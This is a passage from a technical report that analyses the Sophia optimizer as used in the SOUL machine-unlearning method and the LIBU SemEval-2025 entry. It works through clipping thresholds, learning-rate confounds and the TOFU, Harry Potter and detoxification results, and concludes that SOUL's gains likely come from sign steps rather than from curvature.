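where $B$ is the batch size. On average this gives the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix, so it is never negative. The factor $B$ compensates for averaging: gradients on sampled labels have an expected value of zero, so taking the mean of $B$ independent ones makes the expected square $B$ times smaller.

AdamW computes its squared gradients from the real labels instead and takes a square root before dividing. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, describes gradient variance and curvature as related but not identical.

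### Clipping and curvature in pretraining

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on web text with several optimizers. One of the baselines was Lion, a first-order optimizer that takes sign steps. After equal numbers of steps, the validation losses (lower is better) were:

| Model size | AdamW | Lion | Sophia, Hutchinson | Sophia, Gauss-Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2.921 | 2.924 | 2.901 | 2.875 |
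| 355M | 2.691 | 2.678 | 2.645 | 2.627 |
| 770M | 2.613 | not listed | 2.554 | 2.524 |

Training loss falls slowly at this stage, so even these small differences can represent many steps. Liu and colleagues report that Sophia reached AdamW's loss in half as many steps. Lion achieved about a fifth of Sophia's improvement at 355 million weights and none at 125 million, so sign steps alone do not seem to explain the gain.

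The team also removed parts of the optimizer, retuning the learning rate each time. With clipping but no curvature, which amounts to a sign step on the averaged gradient, training went better than with AdamW. Adding the Gauss-Newton estimate of curvature improved it much further. With curvature but no clipping, training diverged when they refreshed the estimate every five steps, so they had to refresh it every two. With clipping, the estimate can be refreshed less often. On a 30-million-weight model, refreshing it every hundred steps still beat AdamW.

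Another variant kept the cap but used the real labels instead of sampled ones, which turns the estimate into an empirical Fisher diagonal. It did worse than the Gauss-Newton version.

This is decent evidence that curvature helps in pretraining, since the versions with and without it each had a tuned learning rate. The claimed twofold speed-up is less secure because it depends on how well AdamW was tuned. For the 125M and 355M models, Liu and colleagues searched only over the peak learning rate and took all other settings from the 30M model. For larger models, they raised the learning rate until another 25 percent would have made training diverge, but the largest stable rate may not be the best. Sophia's lead over AdamW grew with model size on web text, but on the Pile, another text collection, it fell from 0.032 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.023 at 6.6 billion. *Navigating LLM Valley* supports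 Sophia only conditionally, arguing that a curvature estimate may give a better preconditioner when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others.

Liu and colleagues also proved a convergence result, for a simplified Sophia that uses the full Hessian and clips along its eigenvectors. On a strictly convex loss with $d$ weights, the number of steps needed to come within $\delta$ of the minimum loss grows at most like

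$$d\,\frac{L(\theta_0) - \min L}{\mu R^2} + \ln\frac{\mu R^2}{32\, d\, \delta}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the smallest curvature at the minimum, and $R$ is a distance over which the Hessian changes by at most about a factor of two. The left-hand term covers the approach, when the cap limits the steps, and the logarithm covers the fast Newton-like phase near the minimum. The bound does not depend on the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, whereas the convergence of sign steps does, even on simple quadratic losses.

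Gradient ascent (GA) has no minimum to approach, so it never reaches the phase where curvature has an advantage under the theorem.

### SOUL's version

Jia and colleagues use Sophia's update with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.95$, $\gamma = 0.04$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$. Each step of SOUL goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the chosen unlearning loss, for instance GradDiff.
2. Update the gradient average $m$.
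3. Estimate the Hessian's diagonal and update the curvature average $h$.
4. Change the weights by $\eta$ times the clipped ratio. For forget data the algorithm adds this change (ascent mode), and for retain data it subtracts it (descent mode).

The ascent mode is the one-shot influence update with Sophia's diagonal Hessian estimate in place of the full Hessian. If the loss trains the model to give a fixed refusal such as "I'm not sure", it has no term to maximize, so only the descent mode applies.

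It is not obvious how the two modes combine, but SOUL probably takes a single descent step on the whole GradDiff loss, in which the minus sign on the forget term already makes the step ascend the forget loss. Separate steps on forget and retain data would each need their own average $m$, since otherwise an ascent step would also follow the stored retain gradients uphill, but the algorithm has only one $m$. Separate steps would also make the retain weight $\lambda$ almost irrelevant, because multiplying a gradient by a positive number does not change its sign, yet Jia and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ by grid search.

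On that reading, a capped weight moves by

$$-\eta\; \text{sign}(-m_f + \lambda m_r),$$

where $m_f$ and $m_r$ are the averaged gradients of the ordinary training loss on the forget and retain sets. Take $m_f = 0.003$ and $m_r = 0.002$. With $\lambda = 1$ the sum is −0.001, and the weight moves by $\eta$ in the direction that helps forgetting. With $\lambda = 2$ the sum is +0.001, and the weight moves just as far in the direction that helps retention. Plain gradient descent would hardly move this weight in either case, because the two gradients nearly cancel. So in a capped step, $\lambda$ determines which objective wins each weight, and the winner takes a full step however narrow its margin.

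SOUL estimates curvature by squaring each entry of the gradient, and it refreshes the estimate at every step. The published algorithm does not specify whether this gradient comes from the forget batch, the retain batch or the combined loss, or whether it is computed on sampled or real answers. The choice matters because the best argument for using curvature in unlearning is that it protects the weights on which retained behaviour depends, and this requires an estimate from the retain set. Squaring the combined gradient can have the opposite effect. If a weight's forget and retain gradients are large but cancel, its estimated curvature is near zero even though both objectives depend on it heavily.

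The factor $B$ is uncertain too. SOUL leaves it out of both the printed update and the description of the estimate as a squared gradient. Software versions of Sophia commonly store the squared gradient without $B$ and multiply by $B$ when they divide. The documentation page *SophiaG* gives the denominator as $\rho B h + \epsilon$, where $\rho$ is the constant that Liu and colleagues call $\gamma$. LMFlow, a toolkit for fine-tuning language models, includes a copy of the original Sophia code with defaults of $\rho = 0.04$ and $B = 5120$. SOUL's $\gamma$ is also 0.04, so it may be a default carried over from such code. SOUL's experiments use a batch size of 1, so $B$ may have been anywhere from 1 to the default of 5,120.

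### When curvature sets the step

SOUL's constants are enough to work out which weights the curvature estimate can affect. The calculation below is this report's own.

Suppose that a weight's gradient stays at a steady value $g$. Then $m = g$, and without the factor $B$, $h = g^2$. Before clipping, the ratio has size

$$\frac{|g|}{\max(0.04\, g^2,\; 10^{-5})}.$$

Once $0.04\,g^2$ exceeds the floor of $10^{-5}$, this simplifies to $25/|g|$, which is below the cap of 1 only if $|g|$ is above 25. The full range looks like this:

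| Size of the steady gradient | Distance the weight moves | What sets the distance |
|---|---|---|
| above 25 | $25\,\eta/\lvert g\rvert$ | the curvature estimate |
| 0.00001 to 25 | $\eta$ | the cap |
| below 0.00001 | $100{,}000\,\eta\,\lvert g\rvert$ | the gradient and the floor |

With the factor $B$, the estimate becomes $Bg^2$ and the threshold drops from 25 to $25/B$, which is 0.78 for $B = 32$, 0.049 for $B = 512$ and 0.0049 for $B = 5{,}120$.

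These thresholds are high for a single weight's gradient in a large model. Suppose the whole gradient of a seven-billion-weight model has length 10. The root mean square of its entries is then about 0.00012. No entry can exceed 10, so without the factor $B$ the curvature estimate sets none of the steps. With $B = 5120$, at most 4.2 million entries can exceed 0.0049, because their squares can add up to no more than 100. Those entries are at most 0.06 percent of the weights, while Liu and colleagues recommend 10 to 50 percent.

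Noise in real gradients lowers the threshold. If a weight's gradient is pure noise, averaging shrinks $m$ to about 0.23 times the gradient's typical size but does not shrink $h$, so the threshold falls from $25/B$ to about $5.7/B$. At $B = 5120$, the curvature could affect roughly one percent of the weights.

Longer gradients could change this. If a failing model's gradient reached length 100, the ceiling would rise from 0.06 percent to 6 percent, and the noisy case would have no useful ceiling. Curvature could therefore matter late in a run that is going badly, provided $B$ is in the thousands.

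The floor also matters more in SOUL than in pretraining, where Liu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-12}$. A typical gradient entry of 0.00012 is only about twelve times SOUL's floor. If the gradient's length shrank from 10 to 0.8, the typical entry would fall below the floor, and its weight would take an ordinary gradient step with a learning rate 100,000 times the nominal one. This step would be shorter than a sign step and would also not use curvature.

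Jia and colleagues point out that without clipping, and with $\gamma = 1$ and a vanishing $\epsilon$, SOUL's update becomes Newton's step with a diagonal Hessian. They also attribute the optimizer's ability to recover performance on the retain set to its adaptive learning rate. But the learning rate does not adapt among capped weights, since they all move by the same $\eta$.

### Squared gradients on a loss that curves downwards

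Where the training loss curves upwards, the GA loss curves downwards, so Newton's method would move the model back towards fitting the forget text. SOUL avoids this by dividing by squared gradients, which leave the direction of each weight's step unchanged because they are always positive. But they are positive whichever way the loss curves, so they don't show the direction of its curvature.

It can also give the wrong amount of curvature. Take a model that chooses between two answers and assigns probability $p$ to the forget answer. The training loss $-\log p$ has slope $-(1-p)$ and curvature $p(1-p)$ as a function of the forget answer's score minus the other answer's score.

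| Probability of the forget answer | Squared slope | Curvature of the training loss | Curvature of the GA loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | −0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0099 | −0.0099 |

At the start of unlearning, when the model still knows the answer, the squared slope is about a hundredth of the curvature. As the model forgets, the squared slope keeps rising while the curvature shrinks back towards zero, so by the end the squared slope is about a hundred times the curvature.

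Sampling the answer from the model would correct this. The sampled answer matches the forget answer with probability $p$, in which case the squared slope is $(1-p)^2$. Otherwise the squared slope is $p^2$. The average is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$, which is the curvature of the training loss. This is why the Gauss-Newton-Bartlett estimator uses labels sampled from the model. Real labels are a poor substitute when the model gives them very low probability, and a forgetting loss lowers the probability of the forget answers.

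The factor $B$ also relies on sampling answers from the model. Gradients on real answers do not average to zero, so multiplying their squared mean by $B$ can overstate the average of their squares. If all examples in a batch had the same gradient, the estimate would be too large by a factor of $B$.

Even in the rare case where $h$ sets the step, it may not measure curvature. When the gradient is steady, the update divides $g$ by $g^2$, so weights with larger gradients move less. A first-order optimizer could apply the same rule, since it requires only the gradient.

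### The same learning rate under AdamW

A sign step and an AdamW step with the same learning rate can differ a great deal in length. While a weight's gradient is steady, both move it by about $\eta$. If the gradient is pure noise, AdamW's average $m$ shrinks relative to $\sqrt{v}$, and its typical step is

$$\eta\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}} = \eta\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{1.9}} \approx 0.23\,\eta.$$

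The sign step still moves the weight by $\eta$ even though $m$ has shrunk, which is more than four times as far as AdamW moves it. These figures hold if $m$ stays above SOUL's floor and AdamW also uses $\beta_1 = 0.9$.

Some of the extra movement comes from noise, which can damage the model without helping it forget. If the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, AdamW would typically move the weight about $45\,\eta$ from its starting point after 2,000 steps, and sign steps would move it about $160\,\eta$. SOUL takes 2,000 steps for 400 forget examples over five epochs.

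Sign steps also move weights faster in useful directions. If a weight's average gradient is a tenth as large as its noise, AdamW moves the weight in the right direction by an average of about $0.10\,\eta$ per step, while sign steps move it by about $0.34\,\eta$. Such weights may be common in SOUL's runs, since each gradient comes from a single forget example and is likely to be noisy.

The tuning advice from Liu and colleagues is consistent with this. They suggest giving Sophia 0.8 times AdamW's learning rate, or three to five times Lion's, which implies that Lion, which takes only sign steps, needs about 0.16 to 0.27 times AdamW's rate. The advice assumes that the updates to 10 to 50 percent of the weights stay below Sophia's cap. If nearly all of them reach the cap, Lion's rate is the better guide for setting Sophia's.

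In the GradDiff experiment on TOFU, Jia and colleagues used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for both AdamW and SOUL, and SOUL forgot far more. Their grid search selected that rate for each optimizer, which makes a simple tuning mistake a less likely explanation. However, using the same learning rate does not make the two optimizers' steps equally long.

Raising AdamW's learning rate would not reproduce SOUL's steps exactly. Multiplying the rate by 3.4 would match the drift of the noisy weight above, but it would also move weights with steady gradients 3.4 times as far. Sign steps spread movement more evenly over the weights, so they differ from AdamW's steps in direction as well as length, and neither difference requires curvature information.

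### NPO's fading gradient

NPO uses its weight $W$ to shorten the steps as forgetting proceeds. If $W$ shrinks all forget gradients equally and there is no retain loss, a sign step cancels this slowdown completely, because $\text{sign}(Wg) = \text{sign}(g)$.

For example, suppose a weight has a steady gradient for 100 steps, then $W$ drops to 0.18 and stays there for another 100. By the end, SGD's step has fallen to 18 percent of its original length. AdamW's has fallen to about 26 percent, because AdamW's average of squared gradients still includes the larger early values. The sign step keeps its original length.

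When a weight's gradient is large enough for $h$ to set the step, fading makes the step larger, which is the opposite of its intended effect. Without the factor $B$, the step is $25\,\eta/|g|$, so if the gradient falls from 100 to 50, the step doubles once the moving averages have caught up.

NPO's slowdown returns when $m$ falls below SOUL's floor of $10^{-5}$, because the step is then proportional to the gradient again. A weight whose gradient starts at 0.00012 reaches this floor when $W$ falls to about 0.08. At NPO's usual setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the forget answer is by then about 40 trillion times less likely than at the start.

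A retain loss restores part of the slowdown earlier. Its gradient does not fade with $W$, so it exceeds the forget gradient on more and more weights, and those weights start moving in the direction that helps retention. The gradients of the forget examples also fade at different rates, which shifts the combined gradient towards the examples the model still remembers. In both cases $W$ changes the direction of a sign step, but each capped weight still moves by the full $\eta$.

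## The SOUL experiments and what they held fixed

SOUL's constants suggest that nearly every weight takes a sign step, or nearly one, for most of a run. The experiments can't confirm this because they compare Sophia as a whole with AdamW. Jia and colleagues found that switching to Sophia increased forgetting greatly under one loss and much less under the others. They also gave the two optimizers different settings in most comparisons.

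### Three tasks, two optimizers

The TOFU experiments started with a LLaMA2-7B chat model trained on facts about all 200 invented authors. The forget set was 20 of those authors, or 400 question-answer pairs. For the copyright task, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B on the Harry Potter novels, then unlearned 200 passages of up to 512 tokens. The third task, detoxification, used 200 harmful answers from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF as the forget set. The retain set for Harry Potter and detoxification was C4, a large collection of web text.

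AdamW and Sophia were each run with GradDiff, NPO and preference optimization (PO), which trains the model to answer forget questions with a refusal such as "I'm not sure." The detoxification runs did not include NPO. The batch size was always 1. Most runs lasted five epochs, or 2,000 steps on TOFU and 1,000 on the other tasks.

SOUL measures accuracy on TOFU with an embedding model, counting a generated answer as correct if it is closer to the correct answer than to any of several wrong ones. The experiments also included a membership inference attack, which tries to detect training data by checking how unlikely a text's least likely tokens are. The attack's score is the probability that it ranks a forget example above a text from outside the fine-tuning data, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

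| Loss and optimizer | Forget accuracy | Forget ROUGE | Membership inference | Retain accuracy | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.25% | 0.980 | 0.789 | 85.75% | 89% | 86.32% |
| GA, AdamW | 66.25% | 0.411 | 0.775 | 63.25% | 42% | 76.92% |
| GradDiff, AdamW | 72.75% | 0.517 | 0.763 | 76.50% | 71% | 79.49% |
| GradDiff, Sophia | 10.25% | 0.022 | 0.216 | 72.25% | 78% | 82.05% |
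| PO, AdamW | 37.00% | 0.088 | 0.791 | 82.75% | 90% | 84.62% |
| PO, Sophia | 28.75% | 0.076 | 0.788 | 82.75% | 90% | 86.32% |
| NPO, AdamW | 16.00% | 0.046 | 0.306 | 80.75% | 85% | 82.91% |
| NPO, Sophia | 16.00% | 0.029 | 0.227 | 81.25% | 89% | 85.47% |

With GradDiff, Sophia cut forget accuracy by 62.5 points more than AdamW did, with a loss of 4.25 points of retain accuracy. The difference in forget accuracy was 8.25 points with PO and zero with NPO.

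Sophia is only slightly better at preserving everything else. The world-facts percentages are consistent with a test of 117 questions, on which the GradDiff gain is three more right answers. The table omits word overlap on the retain set, which was lower with Sophia than with AdamW under all three losses (0.814 against 0.905 under PO). Jia and colleagues' summary chart gives GradDiff a "model utility" of 75.66 with AdamW and 77.43 with Sophia. These figures are plain averages of the three accuracies on the right of the table, not TOFU's official utility score, so the gains on real authors and world facts hide the loss on the retain set.

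### Forget quality without a retrained model

Jia and colleagues kept the name and the statistical test of TOFU's forget quality but compared two sets of truth ratios from the same unlearned model, one on the forget set and one on the retain set. They then subtracted the p-value from one:

$$\text{SOUL's forget quality} = 1 - p(\text{forget set},\ \text{retain set}).$$

The score is high when the model treats the two sets differently, and it doesn't use a retrained model. GradDiff scored 0.02 with AdamW and 1.00 with Sophia. The model had scored 0.36 before unlearning, so unlearning with AdamW worsened the score.

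The measure makes some sense because a successfully retrained model should treat the two sets differently. Maini and colleagues found that it does, with a p-value of about $10^{-19}$, so perfect unlearning would score 1.00. But a model that produces nonsense on the forget set would also score 1.00 if the nonsense shifts the truth ratios. McKinney and colleagues found that SOUL's GradDiff gets a forget quality of $5.56 \times 10^{-14}$ under TOFU's own measure.

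The sample outputs show why a perfect score isn't reassuring. After GradDiff with Sophia, the model answered each of the sampled forget questions with a row of opening curly brackets. On a retain-set question about a writer from Baku, it began the sentence correctly but switched to brackets in the middle of the word "Azerbaijan". NPO with Sophia produced the same string of Cyrillic characters for every sampled forget question. NPO with AdamW did no better, producing rows of quotation marks or repeating the syllable "Rom". A model that had never seen the authors would write an ordinary sentence with an invented name in it.

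Other measures also suggest overshooting. LLaMA2-7B has a ROUGE score of 0.36 on TOFU questions before any training on the invented authors, according to Maini and colleagues, because even a wrong answer shares words with the right one. GradDiff with Sophia scored 0.02, much further below that level than AdamW's 0.52 was above it. (This doesn't mean that AdamW unlearned properly, since its model still got 73 percent of the forget questions right.)

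Jia and colleagues count a lower membership inference score as better, even below 0.5, but an attacker can reverse a detector that is reliably wrong. Reversing the score of 0.216 gives 0.784, almost the same as the 0.789 before unlearning, so the forget examples are still about as easy to identify. After the same reversal, they are harder to identify with NPO and AdamW (0.694) than with NPO and Sophia (0.773). A retrained model would be the proper reference for this score too. Its score might not be 0.5, because the outside texts, which are questions about real authors and world facts, differ from the forget set in more than membership.

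Overshooting is less of a concern for detoxification, because the goal isn't to match a retrained model. A refusal is also a good answer to a harmful request. The detoxification results with PO are therefore easier to accept as reported than the TOFU results with GradDiff.

### Why the loss matters so much

The lack of a gain under NPO probably reflects a limit of the accuracy measure. TOFU has five wrong answers for each question. If the team used all of them, an output unrelated to the question would count as correct about 16.7 percent of the time. Both NPO runs scored 16.00 percent, so neither optimizer had much left to remove. GradDiff with Sophia scored 10.25 percent, which is below chance, but this doesn't show that it forgot more, because a row of brackets contains no less information about an author than other nonsense does.

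A test with jailbreak prompts separates the NPO runs slightly. The prompts included a question-answer pair from the retain set to coax the model into answering. Forget accuracy for NPO rose from 16 to 25 percent with AdamW and from 16 to 20 percent with Sophia, so AdamW may have left a little more knowledge in place. For GradDiff with Sophia, it rose from 10.25 to 16.00 percent, which could again be guesswork.

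Unlike GradDiff's loss, PO's has a minimum. Once the model refuses the forget questions and answers the others, the loss can't fall any further. A difference in step length between the optimizers should therefore show up most under GradDiff, where the largest gap appeared.

The learning rates fit this explanation as well:

| Loss on TOFU | AdamW: learning rate, $\lambda$ | Sophia: learning rate, $\lambda$ | Sophia's extra reduction in forget accuracy |
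|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | $5 \times 10^{-6}$, 0.3 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$, 2 | 62.5 points |
| PO | $2 \times 10^{-5}$, 1 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$, 5 | 8.25 points |
| NPO | $2 \times 10^{-5}$, 5 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$, 1 | 0 points |

The gap between the optimizers was large when they had the same learning rate and small when AdamW's was twice Sophia's. For the noisy weight in the previous section, doubling AdamW's rate would cut the speed advantage of sign steps from a factor of 3.4 to 1.7. Three rows are too few to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the losses, but AdamW clearly could make the model forget on this task with a higher rate and a different loss.

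Changing the loss helped more than changing the optimizer. NPO with AdamW reduced forget accuracy to chance level and kept retain accuracy at 80.75 percent, 8.5 points higher than GradDiff with Sophia.

The SOUL experiments used a fixed batch size, which may also have widened the gap, since noise shortens AdamW's steps but not sign steps. With Maini and colleagues' batch size of 32, the same weight would have 5.7 times less noise, and sign steps would move it only about twice as fast as AdamW.

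### What the grid search settled

Jia and colleagues chose the learning rate and the retain-loss weight $\lambda$ for each run by grid search, which is better than giving the baseline default values. The selected values don't always favour Sophia. On TOFU with GradDiff, the retain loss had nearly seven times as much weight with Sophia as with AdamW. With PO, Sophia had half AdamW's learning rate and five times its retain weight. A lower learning rate and a higher retain weight should both reduce forgetting, yet the models trained with Sophia forgot more in both cases.

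In other comparisons, the settings instead favored more forgetting with Sophia. When LLaMA2-7B was detoxified with PO, toxicity on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts fell from 0.103 to 0.079 with AdamW and to 0.044 with Sophia. But the retain weight was 1 for AdamW and 0.1 for Sophia, and a lower retain weight would encourage more forgetting under any optimizer. For OPT-1.3B on Harry Potter with PO, Sophia's retain weight was one-fiftieth of AdamW's, and its learning rate was twice as high.

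The paper also gives neither the search grid nor the rule for choosing the best run. AdamW's GradDiff run is a surprising choice, since it removed little and scored worse than the untouched model on the paper's own forget quality measure. The grid may have been too narrow, or the selection rule may have favoured utility. AdamW's learning rate was $2 \times 10^{-5}$ with the other losses and a quarter of that with GradDiff, and there are no published results for GradDiff at the higher rate.

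A higher learning rate might have failed. When McKinney and colleagues ran the benchmark's GradDiff baseline on the same forget set, forget ROUGE fell to 0.07, but so did model utility. This is evidence against the simplest step-size explanation, that AdamW only had to go further. It isn't decisive, because that baseline gives the retain loss a weight of 1, while Sophia's run used 2.

Sophia may also have received more tuning than AdamW. The SOUL paper describes Sophia's constants as defaults in one place and as the values most effective for unlearning in another. If those values came from a search, Sophia had several more tuned settings than AdamW, whose averaging constants stayed at their usual values.

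Five of the 13 comparisons with published settings used the same learning rate and the same $\lambda$ for both optimizers, and none of those five is on TOFU. The table below shows BLEU overlap with the original text for Harry Potter and the toxicity score on PKU-SafeRLHF for detoxification. It also shows perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts Wikipedia text. Lower is better for every measure.

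| Task, model, loss | Before unlearning | AdamW | Sophia | Perplexity, AdamW | Perplexity, Sophia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, OPT-1.3B, NPO | 6.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 21.12 | 19.79 |
| Harry Potter, LLaMA2-7B, GradDiff | 3.50 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 11.18 | 10.66 |
| Harry Potter, LLaMA2-7B, NPO | 3.50 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 10.17 | 9.37 |
| Detoxification, OPT-1.3B, PO | 0.112 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 18.26 | 17.97 |
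| Detoxification, LLaMA2-7B, GradDiff | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 8.77 | 8.79 |

Sophia produced more forgetting in three of these comparisons, with lower perplexity each time. In the top row AdamW had already reached zero, and in the bottom row neither optimizer produced much forgetting. In the second row, AdamW removed 82 percent of the overlap and Sophia 88 percent. So Sophia seems to have an advantage at equal nominal settings, though a far smaller one than on TOFU with GradDiff.

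Lower perplexity could come from longer steps as well as from a more careful optimizer. The retain term is ordinary training on web text, which resembles Wikipedia more than Harry Potter. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 59.33 after fine-tuning on the novels, and every unlearning run with a retain term brought that below 38. An optimizer that moves further on the combined loss could make the model both forget more of the novels and recover more of its general ability.

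### The missing runs

A sign-only run would be the most direct test of whether curvature contributes anything. It would keep SOUL's code, learning rate and $\lambda$ but set the curvature estimate $h$ to zero for every weight. The denominator would then be the floor of $10^{-5}$ everywhere, and the cap would set the size of the updates. If forget accuracy stayed near 10 percent, the curvature estimate would not have contributed to the result. The test needs one changed line of code and a half-hour run.

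Another variant would set $h$ to the same value for every weight, such as its average. This would preserve the scale of the denominator and remove only the differences between weights, which a diagonal curvature estimate is supposed to provide. The two variants would give nearly the same result if almost all weights are at the cap.

Neither run would show whether AdamW could have matched Sophia with longer steps. To find out, the team would have had to record the length of each Sophia step and rescale AdamW's step to match, as in the grafting experiments on image classification and translation. Even the total distance from the starting weights would help, but the paper doesn't report it.

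The results also have no error bars or repeated seeds. With 400 forget questions, the choice of questions alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 2 points. The GradDiff gap is far too large for this error to explain. The PO gap is roughly two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real for these two models, but it could change with another seed. Most of the differences on real authors and world facts are too small to interpret.

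### One step against two thousand

Jia and colleagues also compared SOUL with the one-shot influence update on TOFU. The single step barely changed the model, lowering forget accuracy from 85.25 to 84.25 percent (four questions) and raising retain accuracy by a quarter of a point. SOUL with GradDiff lowered forget accuracy to 10.25 percent. They conclude that a static update lacks optimization power and that repeating it solves the problem.

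The comparison changes too much at once to support this. SOUL takes 2,000 steps, recomputes the gradient each time, includes a retain loss and uses a different update rule. It also almost certainly moves the weights much further. If a model still gets 84 percent of the forget questions right, the step may have been in a bad direction, or in a good direction but much too short. Heavy damping would make the step too short, but the paper doesn't give the damping or the curvature approximation it used.

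Multiplying the single update by 10, 100 and 1,000 would have distinguished these possibilities with little compute. If some multiple had lowered forget accuracy without badly hurting performance on the retain set, that would have shown that repeated updates weren't necessary.

### An adaptive learning rate as the explanation

Jia and colleagues plotted accuracy after each epoch on TOFU to explain SOUL's advantage. SOUL's forget accuracy fell quickly, and its retain accuracy recovered as the run went on. GradDiff with AdamW forgot more slowly, and GA lost a lot of retain accuracy in the last epoch. The team credits the fast forgetting to the influence-style update and the recovery to the second-order optimizer's adaptive learning rate.

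But AdamW's learning rate adapts too, and it adapts more than Sophia's when most weights' updates are capped. GA's failure to recover is also weak evidence about optimizers, because GA has no retain loss to help it recover.

A first-order optimizer can also produce a recovery. In the original TOFU experiments, all with AdamW, Maini and colleagues saw GradDiff and PO follow a zig-zag path in which model utility dropped sharply at the start and then gradually rose again, while forget quality decayed. They attribute this to an unstable balance between the two loss terms. The same could happen under Sophia, especially with a retain weight of 2, because the retain gradient grows as the model deteriorates on the retain set and so sets the direction of more of the capped steps.

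The running times point to the same conclusion about curvature:

| Loss on TOFU | AdamW | Sophia |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| PO | 30 minutes | 31 minutes |
| NPO | 32 minutes | 35 minutes |

Memory use was also nearly identical, at about 76,400 MiB for GradDiff with either optimizer. Jia and colleagues present this as an advantage and point out that Sophia's moving averages are much like Adam's.

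Estimating curvature from sampled answers would require a second gradient at every step, adding many minutes to a half-hour run. The timings therefore suggest that SOUL squares the gradient it has already computed for the combined loss on real answers. This would explain why the estimate takes little extra time, but it would also mean that the estimate contains no information that AdamW lacks.

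## Two later systems built on Sophia: a SemEval entry and SIMU

With the constants Jia and colleagues chose for SOUL, the curvature estimate barely affected the steps. A 2025 SemEval entry multiplies the estimate by a constant thirty times larger than SOUL's. SIMU, from the same year, keeps SOUL's update rule but freezes most of the network. Neither includes a fair comparison between Sophia and AdamW, though a November 2026 paper partly provides one.

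### The competition and the entry

In *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe a contest to remove sensitive text from language models. They trained two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 1 billion weights, to memorize invented short stories, invented biographies with phone numbers and addresses, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Twenty-four teams submitted code, which the organizers ran on forget and retain sets the teams had not seen.

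The final score is the average of a task aggregate, a membership score, and accuracy on MMLU. The task aggregate is the harmonic mean of 12 scores that measure how well the model forgets the forget set and keeps the retain set. The membership score is $1 - 2\,|\text{AUC} - 0.5|$, where AUC is the kind of attack score that SOUL reported directly. Unlike SOUL's version, the membership score penalizes overshooting an AUC of 0.5. For the 7B model, the organizers disqualified any entry with an MMLU accuracy below 0.371, three quarters of the accuracy before unlearning.

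*Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Kudelya and Shirnin, 2025) describes a competition entry called LIBU, a two-phase method. LIBU freezes the original weights and trains only low-rank adapters (LoRA), each of which adds the product of two thin matrices to a selected weight matrix. At rank 16, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 weights, less than 1 percent of the matrix's 16.8 million.

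The first phase is a one-shot influence update with a diagonal matrix:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{g_f}{F + \mu}.$$

Here $g_f$ is the averaged forget gradient, $F$ is each weight's average squared gradient on the retain set, and the damping $\mu$ is 0.001. As in Fisher Removal, weights with large retain gradients move less. The influence update normally has a plus sign here. Kudelya and Shirnin say they want to raise the forget-set loss, so their $g_f$ is presumably the gradient of a loss with its sign flipped.

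The second phase runs Sophia for several epochs:

$$\Delta\theta_t = -\eta\;\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{g_t}{\max(\gamma h_t, \epsilon)}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1.2,\quad \epsilon = 10^{-8}.$$

The printed formula uses the current gradient $g_t$ rather than a running average. LIBU estimates the curvature $h_t$ from squared gradients, which it samples at random with probability $\rho = 0.06$. In Kudelya and Shirnin's pipeline diagram, this phase loops only over forget batches, so its estimate cannot identify the weights that the retain set depends on.

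### Whether the new constants matter

The test applied to SOUL also works here, again assuming a steady gradient $g$, a cap of 1 and no batch-size factor. The ratio is $1/(1.2\,|g|)$ once the gradient is large enough that the floor has no effect.

| | SOUL | LIBU |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| $\epsilon$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| Curvature sets the step if the gradient is above | 25 | 0.83 |
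| The floor shortens the step if the gradient is below | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-8}$ |

So the curvature estimate is more likely to set the step in LIBU, but still very unlikely. If the whole gradient has length 10, at most 144 weights can have entries above 0.83, and the adapters of a 7B model normally contain millions. The smaller floor works in the opposite direction. A weight with a gradient of $10^{-6}$ moves by a tenth of $\eta$ in SOUL and by the full $\eta$ in LIBU, so more of LIBU's small gradients produce sign steps. (If SOUL's code did multiply $h$ by a batch constant in the thousands, its curvature estimate would have had more influence than LIBU's.)

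Random sampling weakens the estimate further. If LIBU draws once per update, it refreshes $h$ about every 17 updates. On a forget set of about 1,100 examples, its most cautious configuration would make 137 updates and refresh $h$ about eight times. If $h$ starts at zero, as it usually does in Sophia, every update before the first refresh is almost a pure sign step.

Curvature can have more influence in the first phase. With a damping of 0.001 and retain gradients of length 10, $F$ can exceed the damping for up to 100,000 weights. If LIBU does protect retained knowledge through curvature, that protection probably comes more from the one-shot update than from Sophia.

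### Scores and missing ablations

Kudelya and Shirnin tried three configurations on the 7B model. The table adds two measures of step size, calculated from their settings and scaled so that the third configuration equals 1. The first-phase measure is the learning rate divided by the damping, which sets the step for weights with little retain gradient. The second-phase measure is the number of updates times the learning rate, which is the furthest a capped weight can move. Both measures assume that the paper's single learning rate applies to both phases.

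| Configuration | First-phase step | Second-phase distance | Task aggregate | Membership | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | 0.118 | 0.0 | 0.354 | 0.157 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.182 | 0.0 | 0.482 | 0.221 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.280 | 0.0 | 0.483 | 0.254 |

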